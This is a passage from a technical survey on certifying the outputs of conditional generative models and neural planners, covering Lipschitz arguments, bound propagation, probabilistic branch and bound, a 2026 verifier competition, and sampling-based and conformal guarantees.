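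Planning under uncertainty has a similar distinction. *Modeling, Control and Numerics of Gas Networks* separates "here-and-now" decisions, which the operator makes before the uncertain quantities are known, from "wait-and-see" decisions, which can respond to them. Choosing a single latent set is a here-and-now decision, and the map makes it a wait-and-see decision by allowing the set to depend on y.

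The definitions in certified guidance allow for this, because Giacomarra and colleagues write the new latent distribution as depending on y. *Latent Barrier Steering* similarly defines its set of safe latents for a fixed task context. The map has a simple formula for the one-line generator, but nobody has a formula for a neural planner, where the acceptable set may split in two or vanish as the starting position moves past an obstacle.

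### Between the certified points

One could try to build the map by certifying many conditions and filling in the rest. Suppose proofs exist at y = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. These 101 proofs are compatible with near-certain failure in between. Change the generator to

x = y + 0.5z + 10·ReLU(1 − 1000·|y − 0.505|).

The added term is zero at all 101 points, so every proof remains correct. At y = 0.505 the term equals 10, and x lies in [−1, 1] only if z is between about −23 and −19, which practically never happens. A ReLU network can represent this term exactly because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

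Ordinary training may be unlikely to produce such an extreme spike, but the 101 proofs do not rule it out. Kvasov and Sergeyev (2015), in *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems*, make the general point that without assumptions about a function, no finite number of evaluations guarantees getting close to its minimum, because the function may have very high and narrow peaks. Lakshmanan (2024), in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model*, argues similarly that two functions can agree at every queried point and differ elsewhere, so no algorithm that only queries values can tell them apart.

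A limit on how fast the function changes removes this obstacle. A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. If s(yᵢ) is known at several points yᵢ, then at any other y

s(y) ≥ the largest of the values s(yᵢ) − L·|y − yᵢ|,

which is the bound that Kvasov and Sergeyev describe for general functions. For the original generator without the spike, L = 0.8 is valid for s. Knowing s at only y = 0 and y = 1 then proves s(y) ≥ 0.32 on the whole range. Five evenly spaced points raise this to 0.49, close to the true minimum of 0.50.

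The same reasoning can extend one latent box to neighbouring conditions if the outputs meet the requirement with some margin. At y = 0, latents in [−1, 1] give outputs in [−0.5, 0.5], which leaves a margin of 0.5. The output shifts by the same amount as y, so the box works at every condition within 0.5. The largest box at y = 0, [−2, 2], gives outputs right up to the limits, so it has no margin and does not work at any other condition.

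This conflicts with how certified guidance builds its boxes, because enlarging each box until the proof fails uses up margin. Some margin may remain because the computed bounds are loose, but the proof does not record how much because the verifier checks a yes-or-no value. A box meant for a range of conditions should stop growing earlier. In the example, shrinking the box from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1] lowers its probability from 0.954 to 0.68 but lets it cover all conditions from −0.5 to 0.5.

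*Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) applies the same ideas to a controller that must satisfy infinitely many constraints. Checking finitely many is enough if a control law exists that meets all of them with a strict margin, and if the spacing between the checked ones is at most that margin divided by a combined Lipschitz constant. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) also uses Lipschitz constants to extend a certificate from a grid to the full state space, but reports that interval propagation generally gives tighter bounds.

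The Lipschitz constant itself needs a proof. *Latent Barrier Steering* assumes in its theory that nearby latents decode to nearby paths, but acknowledges that its training objective encourages this without guaranteeing it. A proven constant can also be too large to help. With the spike included, the generator's constant with respect to y is about 10,000, so a margin of 0.5 covers only conditions within 0.00005 of a certified one. Covering the range from 0 to 1 would take about 10,000 certified points. With more than one input coordinate, the numbers of points needed for each coordinate multiply, and Lakshmanan notes that a grid search needs exponentially many queries even when the constant is known.

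### Certifying each request when it arrives

A robot needs certificates only for the starting positions it visits. It could wait for a condition y, run the certification procedure for that y, and release a path only if the procedure finds a box. If the verifier is sound, every path released this way meets the specification, without any assumption about how the network behaves between conditions.

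Certifying conditions one at a time is far too slow for many uses. A robot that replans once a second for ten minutes makes 600 requests. At the run times reported for certified guidance, even one verification per request would take a total of 20 hours for a GAN and 50 days for a diffusion model.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes training a small network to imitate the verifier's verdicts as one way to reduce this computation. The assurance then depends on the training data and on how well the network approximates the verifier, so the answer is no longer a proof. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, do the heavy computation in advance by verifying a library of reference paths. They then use the library online to imitate the original planner whenever this is safe.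 This keeps the proofs, but a finite library covers only the situations for which its entries were verified.

*Latent Barrier Steering* corrects a single latent at request time instead of searching for a certified box. The steering provably reaches a safe latent in finite time, provided that the latent stays inside a chosen region and that, at every unsafe point in that region, the safety margin has a slope the steering can follow. Where these conditions fail, a second stage has to repair the path directly.

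Certification on request may also return nothing, which, like the verdict "unknown", does not show whether acceptable latents exist. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) makes a related distinction for planners that choose sequences of software actions. Its runtime checks give guarantees about the actions carried out, but only exhaustive search can certify that no plan exists.

Before deployment, a developer knows that any path the system releases will be correct, but not how often it will release one. A planner that refuses every request has the same guarantee. An operator who needs a path from every loading bay in a warehouse has to learn the refusal rate separately, by testing requests or by proving that B(y) is non-empty over the whole range.

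The robot also may not know y exactly. If its sensors report y = 0 but the true value is 0.1, the acceptable latents run from −2.2 to 1.8. A sampler restricted to [−2, 2] then fails 1.4% of the time, even though the proof for y = 0 is correct.

In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect when controlling a drone that carries a suspended load through a gate. They compared safety certificates evaluated at a single estimated state with certificates evaluated over the whole set of possible states. The drone passed without collision in 5 of 5 attempts with the set-based check, 1 of 5 with the point-based check, and 2 of 5 with the point-based check plus a fixed safety margin. Five attempts per method is a small sample, but the individual checks showed the same pattern, with 4.1% passing the point-based version and failing the set-based one. Even certification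 on request therefore needs proofs over small sets of conditions.

### Conditions with no acceptable output

Some conditions make the requirement impossible to satisfy. Giacomarra and colleagues evaluate the formula on the whole path, including the given starting position. If the start lies inside an obstacle, "always avoid the obstacle" is false at time zero for every latent, so s(y) = 0. One such start in Y reduces both the worst-condition and the simultaneous probability to 0. If such starts are rare, the average hardly changes, so it can be high even though the planner always fails from some starts.

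A guarantee for every condition must therefore either exclude the impossible ones or allow the model to refuse. Impossible conditions are easy to exclude when a simple test identifies them, such as checking a map for starts inside an obstacle. They are harder to exclude when the start looks harmless, such as when a vehicle is on the road but moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall. Defining the permitted set as "all conditions where verification succeeds" would make the guarantee true, but nobody could tell in advance which conditions it covers.

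If the model may refuse, the guarantee becomes "for every y in Y, the model returns an acceptable output or returns nothing". A model that always refuses would satisfy this, so the guarantee needs a second clause that limits refusals, such as a list of conditions for which the model must return an output.

A designer can also change the requirement. Barrier functions can keep a system inside a safe set, but with a suitable correction rate, as *Latent Barrier Steering* explains, they also make a system that starts outside the set enter it in finite time. If a system starts where it cannot avoid being in an obstacle's safety zone, a requirement to leave the zone within five seconds and stay out may still be achievable.

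No sharp line separates the conditions the model can handle from those it cannot. In the one-line example, every condition has acceptable latents because a normal variable has no upper or lower limit. At y = 10, the acceptable latents lie between −22 and −18, a range the variable falls in with a probability of about 10⁻⁷². A sampler restricted to that range would be certified with probability 1, but it would use only latents that training practically never produces. Giacomarra and colleagues warn that ordinary guidance towards an infeasible requirement can push a model away from its data, so that its outputs are unreliable and meet the requirement only by coincidence. A proof would guarantee that the outputs meet the requirement, but it would not make them reliable.

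A guarantee over a conditioning space should therefore also state a minimum for p(B(y)), the share of the original latent probability in the certified set. With a minimum of 0.01, the one-line generator can be certified for conditions between about −2.16 and 2.16, and it should produce no output for conditions outside that range.

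## Can a verifier cover a whole range of conditions at once?

Bound propagation treats a condition like any other input to the network. A developer can supply an interval for y as well as a box for z, and the resulting bounds hold for every y in the interval and every z in the box. Whether the bounds are tight enough to prove anything depends on the width of the interval, the number of coordinates in y and the depth of the network.

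### Bounding the probability of failure over a range

Dvijotham and colleagues worked out how to bound a generator's probability of failure over random latents for a whole range of conditions. The output must satisfy a linear inequality. Let v(z, y) = c·G(z, y) + d, where G is the generator, z is the latent, y is the condition, and c and d are chosen so that the output breaks the inequality when v(z, y) ≥ 0. They aim to show that P(v(z, y) ≥ 0) ≤ ε for every y in a box Y.

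1. Restrict z to a box [α, β]. Bound propagation then gives lower and upper limits for every neuron, valid for all z in the box and all y in Y.
2. For a given z, look for the y in Y that makes v largest, with each layer's equation as a constraint. Solving this exactly is too hard, so replace the equations with penalty terms, each weighted by a number called a multiplier. This technique, Lagrangian duality, leaves a separate and usually easy maximisation for each neuron. For any choice of multipliers, the result D(z) is at least v(z, y) for every y in Y and every z in the box.
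3. The latent z enters the network only through the first layer, which is linear, so D has the form D(z) = g + ν·z. For standard normal latents, ν·z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖ν‖. The probability that D(z) ≥ 0 is therefore Φ(g/‖ν‖), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
4. Outside the box, D is not a valid bound, so count every latent there as a failure. This gives

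P(v(z, y) ≥ 0) ≤ Φ(g/‖ν‖) + P(z is outside [α, β]).

Any choice of multipliers and box gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can search for the tightest one. A larger box contains more latents but loosens the limits on the neurons' values.

A small generator with two latents shows the steps in numbers. Let

x = y + 0.3z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.1·ReLU(z₁),

and require x < 2 for every y from 0 to 0.2. Restrict z₁ to [−4, 4]. (The other latent enters only linearly and needs no limit.) On this interval, ReLU(z₁) is at most (z₁ + 4)/2, so for every y in the range

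x − 2 ≤ −1.6 + 0.35z₁ + 0.4z₂.

The right-hand side is a normal variable with mean −1.6 and standard deviation 0.53, and it reaches zero with probability 0.0013. Adding the 0.00006 probability that z₁ falls outside its interval gives a proven upper bound of 0.0014 on the failure probability. The true failure probability at y = 0.2, the worst condition, is about 0.0007.

A single box of safe latents does much worse here. The best one requires both z₁ and z₂ to be below 2.25, which excludes 2.4% of the probability. It rejects every latent with one large coordinate, even when the other coordinate is low enough to compensate. Certified guidance uses boxes because it has to sample from them, but bounding a probability doesn't require a set that is easy to sample.

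The function D(z) accounts for the worst condition at each latent, so the method proves the simultaneous guarantee as well as the worst-condition one.

### The neural-process experiment

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process, a model that learns a distribution over functions. The model takes a few points on an unknown curve, samples a latent, and predicts the curve's height at any target position. The target position is the condition y, and a single latent determines the whole curve.

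The training curves were cumulative distribution functions, which rise from 0 to 1. The tested part of the network had three hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. For each 0.02-wide interval of target positions, with ε = 0.01, the verifier computed the lowest ceiling it could prove the prediction stays below with probability at least 0.99, and also the highest provable floor. Both rose with the target position, as expected for curves of this kind.

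This does not prove that the individual curves rise, because a curve can dip between rising lower and upper bounds. The framework can express the stronger property by giving the network two positions y₁ ≤ y₂ with the same latent and requiring the prediction at y₁ to be no higher than at y₂. The paper explains this encoding, but its experiment covers only the lower and upper bounds.

Covering positions from 0 to 1 takes 50 intervals. If a planner draws a new latent for each request, the 0.99 guarantee also holds over the full range, because each request falls into one interval. If one latent generates a whole curve, the failure probabilities of up to 0.01 per interval add up, and Boole's inequality guarantees only a probability of at least 0.5 that the curve stays below all 50 ceilings.

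In 2021, Leonard Berrada, Dvijotham and colleagues generalised the duality step by replacing the constant multipliers with functions of the values in each layer. They showed that the best choice of functions makes the bound exact, but in practice they restricted the functions to simple forms that a computer can optimise.

### Splitting latents and conditions

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) extends branch and bound from yes-or-no questions to probabilities. In a simple version, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of the latent boxes where the requirement provably holds, which gives a lower limit on the probability that the requirement holds overall. One minus the total probability of the boxes where it provably fails gives an upper limit. The algorithm then splits the undecided boxes to bring the two limits closer together.

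To cover a range of conditions, the algorithm has to split the conditions as well as the latents. Some latents work at one condition in the range and fail at another, so splitting only the latents leaves them undecided, however small the latent boxes become.

The generator x = y + 0.5z, where x must lie in [−1, 1], shows the effect. The table gives the tightest bounds on s(y) that hold for every y in a range once the latent boxes are very small.

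| Range of y | Proven lower limit on s(y) | Proven upper limit on s(y) | True values of s(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.84 |

On the full range from −1 to 1, only the single latent z = 0 works at every condition, so the limits are useless. If the range is split at 0, each half has a lower limit of 0.48, by symmetry. This proves a worst-condition guarantee of 0.48 on the full range, and splitting each half again raises it to almost 0.50, the true minimum. A method that proves simultaneous guarantees on small ranges can therefore prove a worst-condition guarantee on a large one.

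The same splits also produce the map from conditions to latent sets needed to cover a range of conditions. The map is a lookup table with one entry for each small range of y, called a cell. For the cell from 0.5 to 1, the entry is the interval [−3, 0], and every latent in it works at every condition in the cell. When a request arrives, the sampler finds the cell containing y and draws from that cell's latents. If the verifier found no latents for a cell, the system refuses requests for conditions in that cell.

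In the one-line generator, every cell narrower than 2 has such an interval. The cells have to be narrow compared with the distance over which the acceptable latents shift, but the total range can be as wide as the developer likes. (Far from 0 the intervals still exist, but they contain only very improbable latents.)

### Outputs that follow a curve

Linear bounds enclose the possible values in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its members. This is a problem when the real outputs follow a curve. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) gives the example of a generator that turns a head from one side to the other as its latent moves along a line. Every convex set that contains the first and last images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless blend of two faces that the generator never produces. A proof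 about a classifier's answers on the turning head would have to cover this image too.

A planner can have the same problem. Suppose the starting position moves from west to east round the north side of a pillar, and the first waypoint moves round it too. The waypoint never touches the pillar, but the straight line between its western and eastern positions runs through it.

Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine, starts with a line segment of inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it turns the segment into a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. Tracking the chain exactly avoids the convexity problem, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes and keeps the long segments exact. Each piece carries a weight equal to the share of the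 original segment that leads to it.

In the paper's worked example, a chain of four segments has weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A ReLU layer cuts two of them in half, making six segments. ApproxLine merges the five shorter segments into one box with weight 0.6. After the last layer, the whole box meets the requirement, but the remaining segment contains a violation, so at least 60% of the original line meets the requirement.

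Mirman and colleagues report that the method scales to networks of nearly 100,000 neurons, several orders of magnitude larger than the network of Dvijotham and colleagues. It also gives both lower and upper bounds on the probability. But it covers only a line. That suits a condition with one coordinate, such as a camera angle, but the starting positions in a room form a surface, and any finite number of lines leaves gaps on it. The 60% in the example is also a share of positions along the line, and does not account for the other latents the generator might draw.

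### A conditional generator in the 2026 competition

In the image-generator benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the verifier must show that the estimated distance to a vehicle stays close to the requested one while the condition and four noise inputs all vary within small ranges. The benchmark has 21 instances on 8 networks, which range from 500,000 to 68 million parameters and include vision transformers. The time limits add up to six hours, an average of about 17 minutes per instance.

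| Tool | Proved | Refuted with a counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| N2v | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The last column combines timeouts, errors and the verdict "unknown". Two more tools gave answers that the organisers scored as wrong. SobolBox, which estimates the output range from samples, gave 2 wrong answers and 19 correct ones. Its developer describes its claims of proof as high-confidence but unsound. Agate received 18 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

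The best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances, so network size was evidently not the main obstacle. Proofs were harder to obtain than counterexamples, and four of the eight tools in the table proved none of the properties. At least 12 of the 21 properties were false, meaning that in those cases the estimated distance differed too much from the requested one. The proposers chose a range of architectures and image sizes to vary the difficulty, so 12 out of 21 does not estimate how often such generators fail in use.

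These proofs cover every latent in a small box but involve no probabilities. If the noise inputs were standard normal and each had a range of width 0.1, one box would hold at most 2.5 millionths of the probability. Covering 99% of the probability would take about 13 million such boxes for each small range of distances. Larger boxes would reduce the number, but only where the bounds are tight enough.

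Results on another benchmark suggest how much splitting helps. The benchmark joins a generator to an aircraft's taxiing controller, and its instances let two state variables and two latent inputs vary. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds without splitting, proved 14 of the 59 true properties, while α,β-CROWN, which splits, proved all 59.

### How many cells does it take?

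A developer can cover a conditioning space by dividing it into cells and verifying each entire cell, or by verifying a grid of points and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between them.

If a latent box has a robustness value of at least m at one condition on the grid, it also works at every condition within a distance m/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the robustness value changes with the condition.

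With a margin of m = 0.1 metres and L = 2, the radius is 0.05 metres. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, each proof covers a square or cube with sides of 0.1 metres. Covering a one-metre square of starting positions takes 10 × 10 = 100 proofs. Covering ten coordinates, each with a range of length 1, takes 10¹⁰.

The next table converts these counts into time, using the 2 minutes per verification that Giacomarra and colleagues reported for a GAN and 120 minutes for a diffusion model. It assumes that each cell needs one verification and that the verifications run one after another.

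| Coordinates in the condition | Cells | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3.3 hours | 8.3 days |
| 4 | 10,000 | 14 days | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 10 billion | 38,000 years | 2.3 million years |

Four coordinates are enough to describe a position and velocity in the plane. Running cells in parallel would shorten these times, but growing latent boxes would lengthen them. If a GAN needed 20 boxes per cell and 100 verifications per box, even the two-coordinate case would take about 280 days on one machine.

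The number of cells also depends on how distance is measured. If L limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, each cell has to fit inside a ball of radius 0.05. In ten dimensions, the largest cube that fits has sides of about 0.032, so the count rises to about 10¹⁵.

Verifying cells directly can require fewer cells than using a grid with a single constant L. That constant has to be large enough for the place where the generator changes fastest, so it forces small cells everywhere. Bounds computed separately for each cell can be tight where the generator changes slowly, so large cells may pass there. A verifier can start with a few large cells and split only those it cannot decide. It also does not have to split along a coordinate that hardly affects the output.

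In two dimensions, the undecided cells often lie along a curve, such as the edge of the region where planning becomes impossible. Halving the cell width then doubles the number of undecided cells, while the number of cells in a full grid quadruples. In ten dimensions, the corresponding factors are 512 and 1,024, so splitting only the undecided cells saves work, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

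### Why the problem is hard in general

Dvijotham and colleagues point out that checking a requirement over a range of inputs is NP-hard, even approximately. This means that a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems. Nobody has found such methods, and most computer scientists believe none exist. Dvijotham and colleagues also note that computing the probability of failure is intractable even at one fixed condition.

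Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that shows why verification is hard. Each of its networks encodes a logical formula with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. The network has a permitted input with an output of at least 1 exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether such formulas can be made true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

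NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Four tools in the 2026 competition settled all 100 of these instances. A generator that does not encode a logical puzzle may be easier still, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Depth and repeated denoising

Bounds also loosen as a network gets deeper, because any excess in one layer's bounds carries into the next. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees. If the pair's possible values form an upright square, the exact result of one layer is a tilted square of the same size. Interval propagation has to enclose it in an upright box, whose sides are √2 times as long. After 6 layers, the box's sides are 8 times as long as the true square's, and after 50 they are more than 30 million times as long.

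Linear bounds are exact for rotations, but they lose precision at each ReLU that may be on or off. If the input to a ReLU lies between −w and w, the linear upper bound is too high by up to w/2. Loose bounds from one layer make w larger at the next, which increases the error there too. Splitting the range into smaller cells helps because it reduces w and can keep many neurons always on or always off within a cell.

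A diffusion sampler makes this worse because it runs the same network once per denoising step, so six steps of a ten-layer network amount to 60 layers. The condition y also enters at every step. Its value is the same throughout, but interval propagation does not track this, so the bounds also cover cases where y = 0 in one step and y = 1 in the next. Linear bounds can keep track of y across the steps, although the gaps at the ReLUs still accumulate.

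Lipschitz constants have a similar problem, because the simplest way to prove one is to multiply the constants of the separate steps. If each step could double the distance between two paths, the product would be 64 after six steps and about 10¹⁵ after fifty. A margin of 0.1 would certify a radius of 0.0016 after six steps and practically nothing after fifty. The true constant may be much smaller, because each step may shrink the directions that the previous step stretched, but the product does not account for this.

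Training a network with verification in mind can tighten its bounds, but may still leave some properties undecided. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from image classifiers trained this way. When its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these classifiers, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, 14% were undecided. These classifiers process each slightly altered image in a single pass, so the results do not show how well such training would work for a generator that runs many steps.

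### Rounding and software errors

Rounding can undermine a proof, and it also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specification's limits by a small tolerance. But a property can hold throughout the exact range and fail just outside it, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct.

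The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated range. If the output misses the violation threshold by 0.0001 or less, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

For a generator, a simple precaution is to prove that the robustness value exceeds zero by more than the accumulated rounding error of the whole computation, so that rounding cannot turn a pass into a failure. Some tools also account for rounding inside the proof. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain sound under rounding on an ordinary processor, but they make no such claim for graphics processors, which most of the fast tools use. Neighbouring cells should share exactly the same stored boundary value, or a condition could fall between them.

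Software errors are a separate risk, because a program can implement a sound method incorrectly. α,β-CROWN, the winner, gave one answer that the organisers scored as wrong. It was on a benchmark that tests soundness by including properties whose counterexamples standard searches rarely find. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck gave no such answers in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

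A lookup table with thousands of cells depends on thousands of such verdicts. If one is wrong, the guarantee fails for the conditions in that cell. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output a proof of every property they report as verified. A separate program could then check each cell.

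## What can be guaranteed by testing a sample of conditions?

When verifying every cell of a conditioning space is impractical, a developer can draw conditions at random, run the generator on each, and count how many outputs break the specification. This requires only the outputs, so it works on a model of any size, even one whose weights are secret. The count gives a bound on the average failure rate at a stated confidence, whereas a verifier proves a property for every condition in a cell.

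### From a count to a bound

Suppose a developer draws 300 conditions independently from the distribution of requests a planner will receive, with a fresh latent for each, and all 300 paths meet the specification. Let p be the planner's failure rate, averaged over conditions and latents. The probability of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 at p = 1% and lower for any larger p. A planner that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%.

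If some draws fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934 takes over. With k failures in n draws, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability β, where 1 − β is the confidence. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes it as

upper bound = Beta⁻¹(1 − β; k + 1, n − k),

the point below which a beta distribution with those two parameters has a share 1 − β of its probability. For 300 draws at 95% confidence, the bound is 1.0% after no failures, 1.6% after one and 2.6% after three. It uses no large-sample approximation, which matters when failures are rare.

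If no draw fails, the number of draws needed is about 3 divided by the target failure rate. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws, and below one in a million takes about 3 million. The number does not depend on how many coordinates the condition has, so sampling avoids the exponential growth in the number of cells.

The bound assumes independent draws. Three hundred starting positions recorded along one drive through a building contain much less information than 300 separate requests. The developer should also fix the number of draws in advance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the bounds can change abruptly as samples accumulate, so a developer who stops sampling when the bound looks favorable can get one that is too low.

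Choosing among several models causes a similar problem. Suppose 20 planners each fail exactly 1% of the time and each is tested on its own 300 draws. The chance that at least one has no failures is 63%, so a developer who keeps only that planner and reports 95% confidence overstates the confidence. Allowing each planner a twentieth of the 5% error probability restores the overall confidence, by Boole's inequality, but raises the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures from 1% to 2%.

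*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a correction of this kind. Its procedure lets a language model answer without human help when its stated confidence is above a threshold, provided that a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is below a limit. With a limit of 20%, three combinations of model and question set qualified. None qualified at 10%. One of the three had an error rate of only 8.1% on the test questions, but the data weren't sufficient to certify that it met the 10% limit.

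### What a good average can hide

Suppose a warehouse robot receives requests from ten equally common loading bays. If it always succeeds at nine of them and succeeds half the time at the tenth, its average success rate is 95%. A certificate for that average is correct, but it doesn't guarantee 95% success at the tenth bay.

The stronger result from 300 successful draws has the same gap. With an average failure rate of 1%, a start that accounts for 1% of requests could still fail every time. If a start accounts for only one request in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 draws won't include it at all.

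When the conditions form a short list, the developer can test each one separately. To show with 95% confidence that all ten bays have failure rates below 1%, each bay needs 300 draws with no failures. The developer does not have to divide the 5% error among the bays, because the claim requires every bay to pass, and a bay that fails at least 1% of the time would pass its test less than 5% of the time. This is a worst-condition guarantee, and it takes 3,000 draws instead of 300.

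Testing each condition takes a lot of compute when the required precision is high. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies how reliably a defence detects harmful prompts under attack, using one million samples for each of 50 prompts. The full set of runs took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each bound has 99% confidence, but the paper gives no joint guarantee for the 50 prompts. Boole's inequality would guarantee only 50% confidence that all 50 bounds are correct.

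An average guarantee also depends on how common each condition is. If requests from the bad loading bay rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the robot's failure rate rises from 5% to 15%, although the robot has not changed. If no condition becomes more than w times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate grows by at most a factor of w. This limit does not cover conditions that were absent from the test.

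*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* measured the effect of a larger change by setting thresholds on one set of questions and applying them to another. Before any recalibration of the five models' stated confidence, their error rates on the second set exceeded the 20% limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Conformal prediction

A binomial bound estimates how often the model violates a fixed requirement. Conformal prediction instead takes a chosen success rate and finds a threshold that a new example will satisfy at that rate.

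Suppose a planner produces a path for each of nine held-out conditions, and the developer scores each path by how far it ends from its goal. The developer wants a threshold that the next path's score will stay within at least 80% of the time. If the tenth condition comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. It exceeds the eighth-smallest held-out score only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time, so the eighth-smallest score is a valid threshold.

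In general, with n held-out scores and an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new score is at or below this threshold with probability at least k/(n + 1), and therefore at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability. If k is greater than n, the threshold is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 held-out examples for this reason.

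This version is called split conformal prediction, because the developer trains the model on one part of the data and computes the scores on another. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the threshold will then be large. If the score is the negative of a path's STL robustness value, the threshold gives a lower bound on robustness.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the n + 1 examples would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the developer collects the held-out conditions in daylight and uses the robot at night, or if the robot's current path determines its next starting position. Developers often address the second problem by treating a whole run as one example and using its worst score.

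The guarantee also holds only on average over the held-out sets the developer might have drawn. With 200 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 199th-smallest score, so one held-out score lies above it. If there are no ties, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at this threshold is about 2.4%, the same as for one failure in 200 trials. A developer who needs 95% confidence in the threshold they computed can therefore claim a success rate of only about 97.6%.

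### Sets of candidates

Conformal methods usually return a set that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. For a classifier, this might be a short list of labels. A generator has too many possible outputs to list and score. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), a method that forms the set from outputs drawn from the model and uses the conformal step to determine how many to draw.

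For each held-out prompt, GPS counts how many draws the model needs to produce an acceptable output. It stops after a budget of 25 draws and records 26 if none was acceptable. If the model succeeds with probability s(y) on each draw, all of k draws fail with probability (1 − s(y))ᵏ. To keep this at or below α, the number of draws must be at least

ln α / ln(1 − s(y)).

With α = 10%, this gives 4 draws when s(y) = 0.5 and 22 when s(y) = 0.1. At s(y) = 0.05 it gives 45, which is over the budget, so the method abstains. In practice s(y) is unknown, so GPS trains a small predictor to estimate it from the prompt. The conformal step then measures how far the predicted counts fell short on held-out prompts and adds a correction to the count predicted for a new prompt.

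The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α over prompts, the set contains at least one acceptable output, but it does not identify which one. This is useful when a program can check the candidates, for example by running tests on generated code. But for a maths problem whose answer the user does not know, a set of 20 different answers may be of little use even if one is correct. A robot can execute only one path, so it needs a checker to choose an acceptable path from the set.

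Because the guarantee is an average over prompts, it can hold even when the success rate on hard prompts is low. Suppose each draw succeeds with probability 0.9 on 90% of prompts and 0.1 on the other 10%, the hard prompts. Two draws per prompt give an average success rate of 91%, but the rate on the hard prompts is 19%. A good predictor reduces this difference by assigning more draws to hard prompts, but the theorem does not require the predictor to be good.

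Abstentions also count as successes, because in the proof abstaining means returning the set of all possible outputs, which is assumed to contain an acceptable one. Shahrokhi and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini solved about 85% of the problems in a maths benchmark within 25 draws. No method limited to 25 draws can therefore guarantee much more than 85% without abstaining on some problems.

An earlier method, Conformal Language Modeling, abstained on either every prompt or none, and on this benchmark it always abstained until α reached 0.2. GPS can abstain on individual prompts. When α was about 0.1, its better version still returned a set with a correct answer for at least 45% of questions on three benchmarks. A reader who saw only the nominal figure of 90% might expect twice as many.

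### Why every condition is too much to ask

Without assumptions about the data, no statistical method that tests only a sample of conditions can give a guarantee at each condition. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved this in the following sense.

A method sees n examples, each pairing a condition with a numerical outcome, such as the distance by which a path misses its goal. For a new condition y, it returns a set C(y) that should contain the new outcome. Suppose the method guarantees that, whatever distribution the data come from, C(y) contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α at almost every condition y. Then, as Barber and colleagues restate the result, its sets have infinite average length at almost every condition that has probability zero on its own. When conditions vary continuously, the sets have infinite average length at nearly all of them.

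The idea of the proof is that the data can't rule out a sudden change near any particular condition:

1. Pick a condition and a small neighbourhood around it that contains one millionth of the probability. With 300 examples, there is a 99.97% chance that none of them falls inside.
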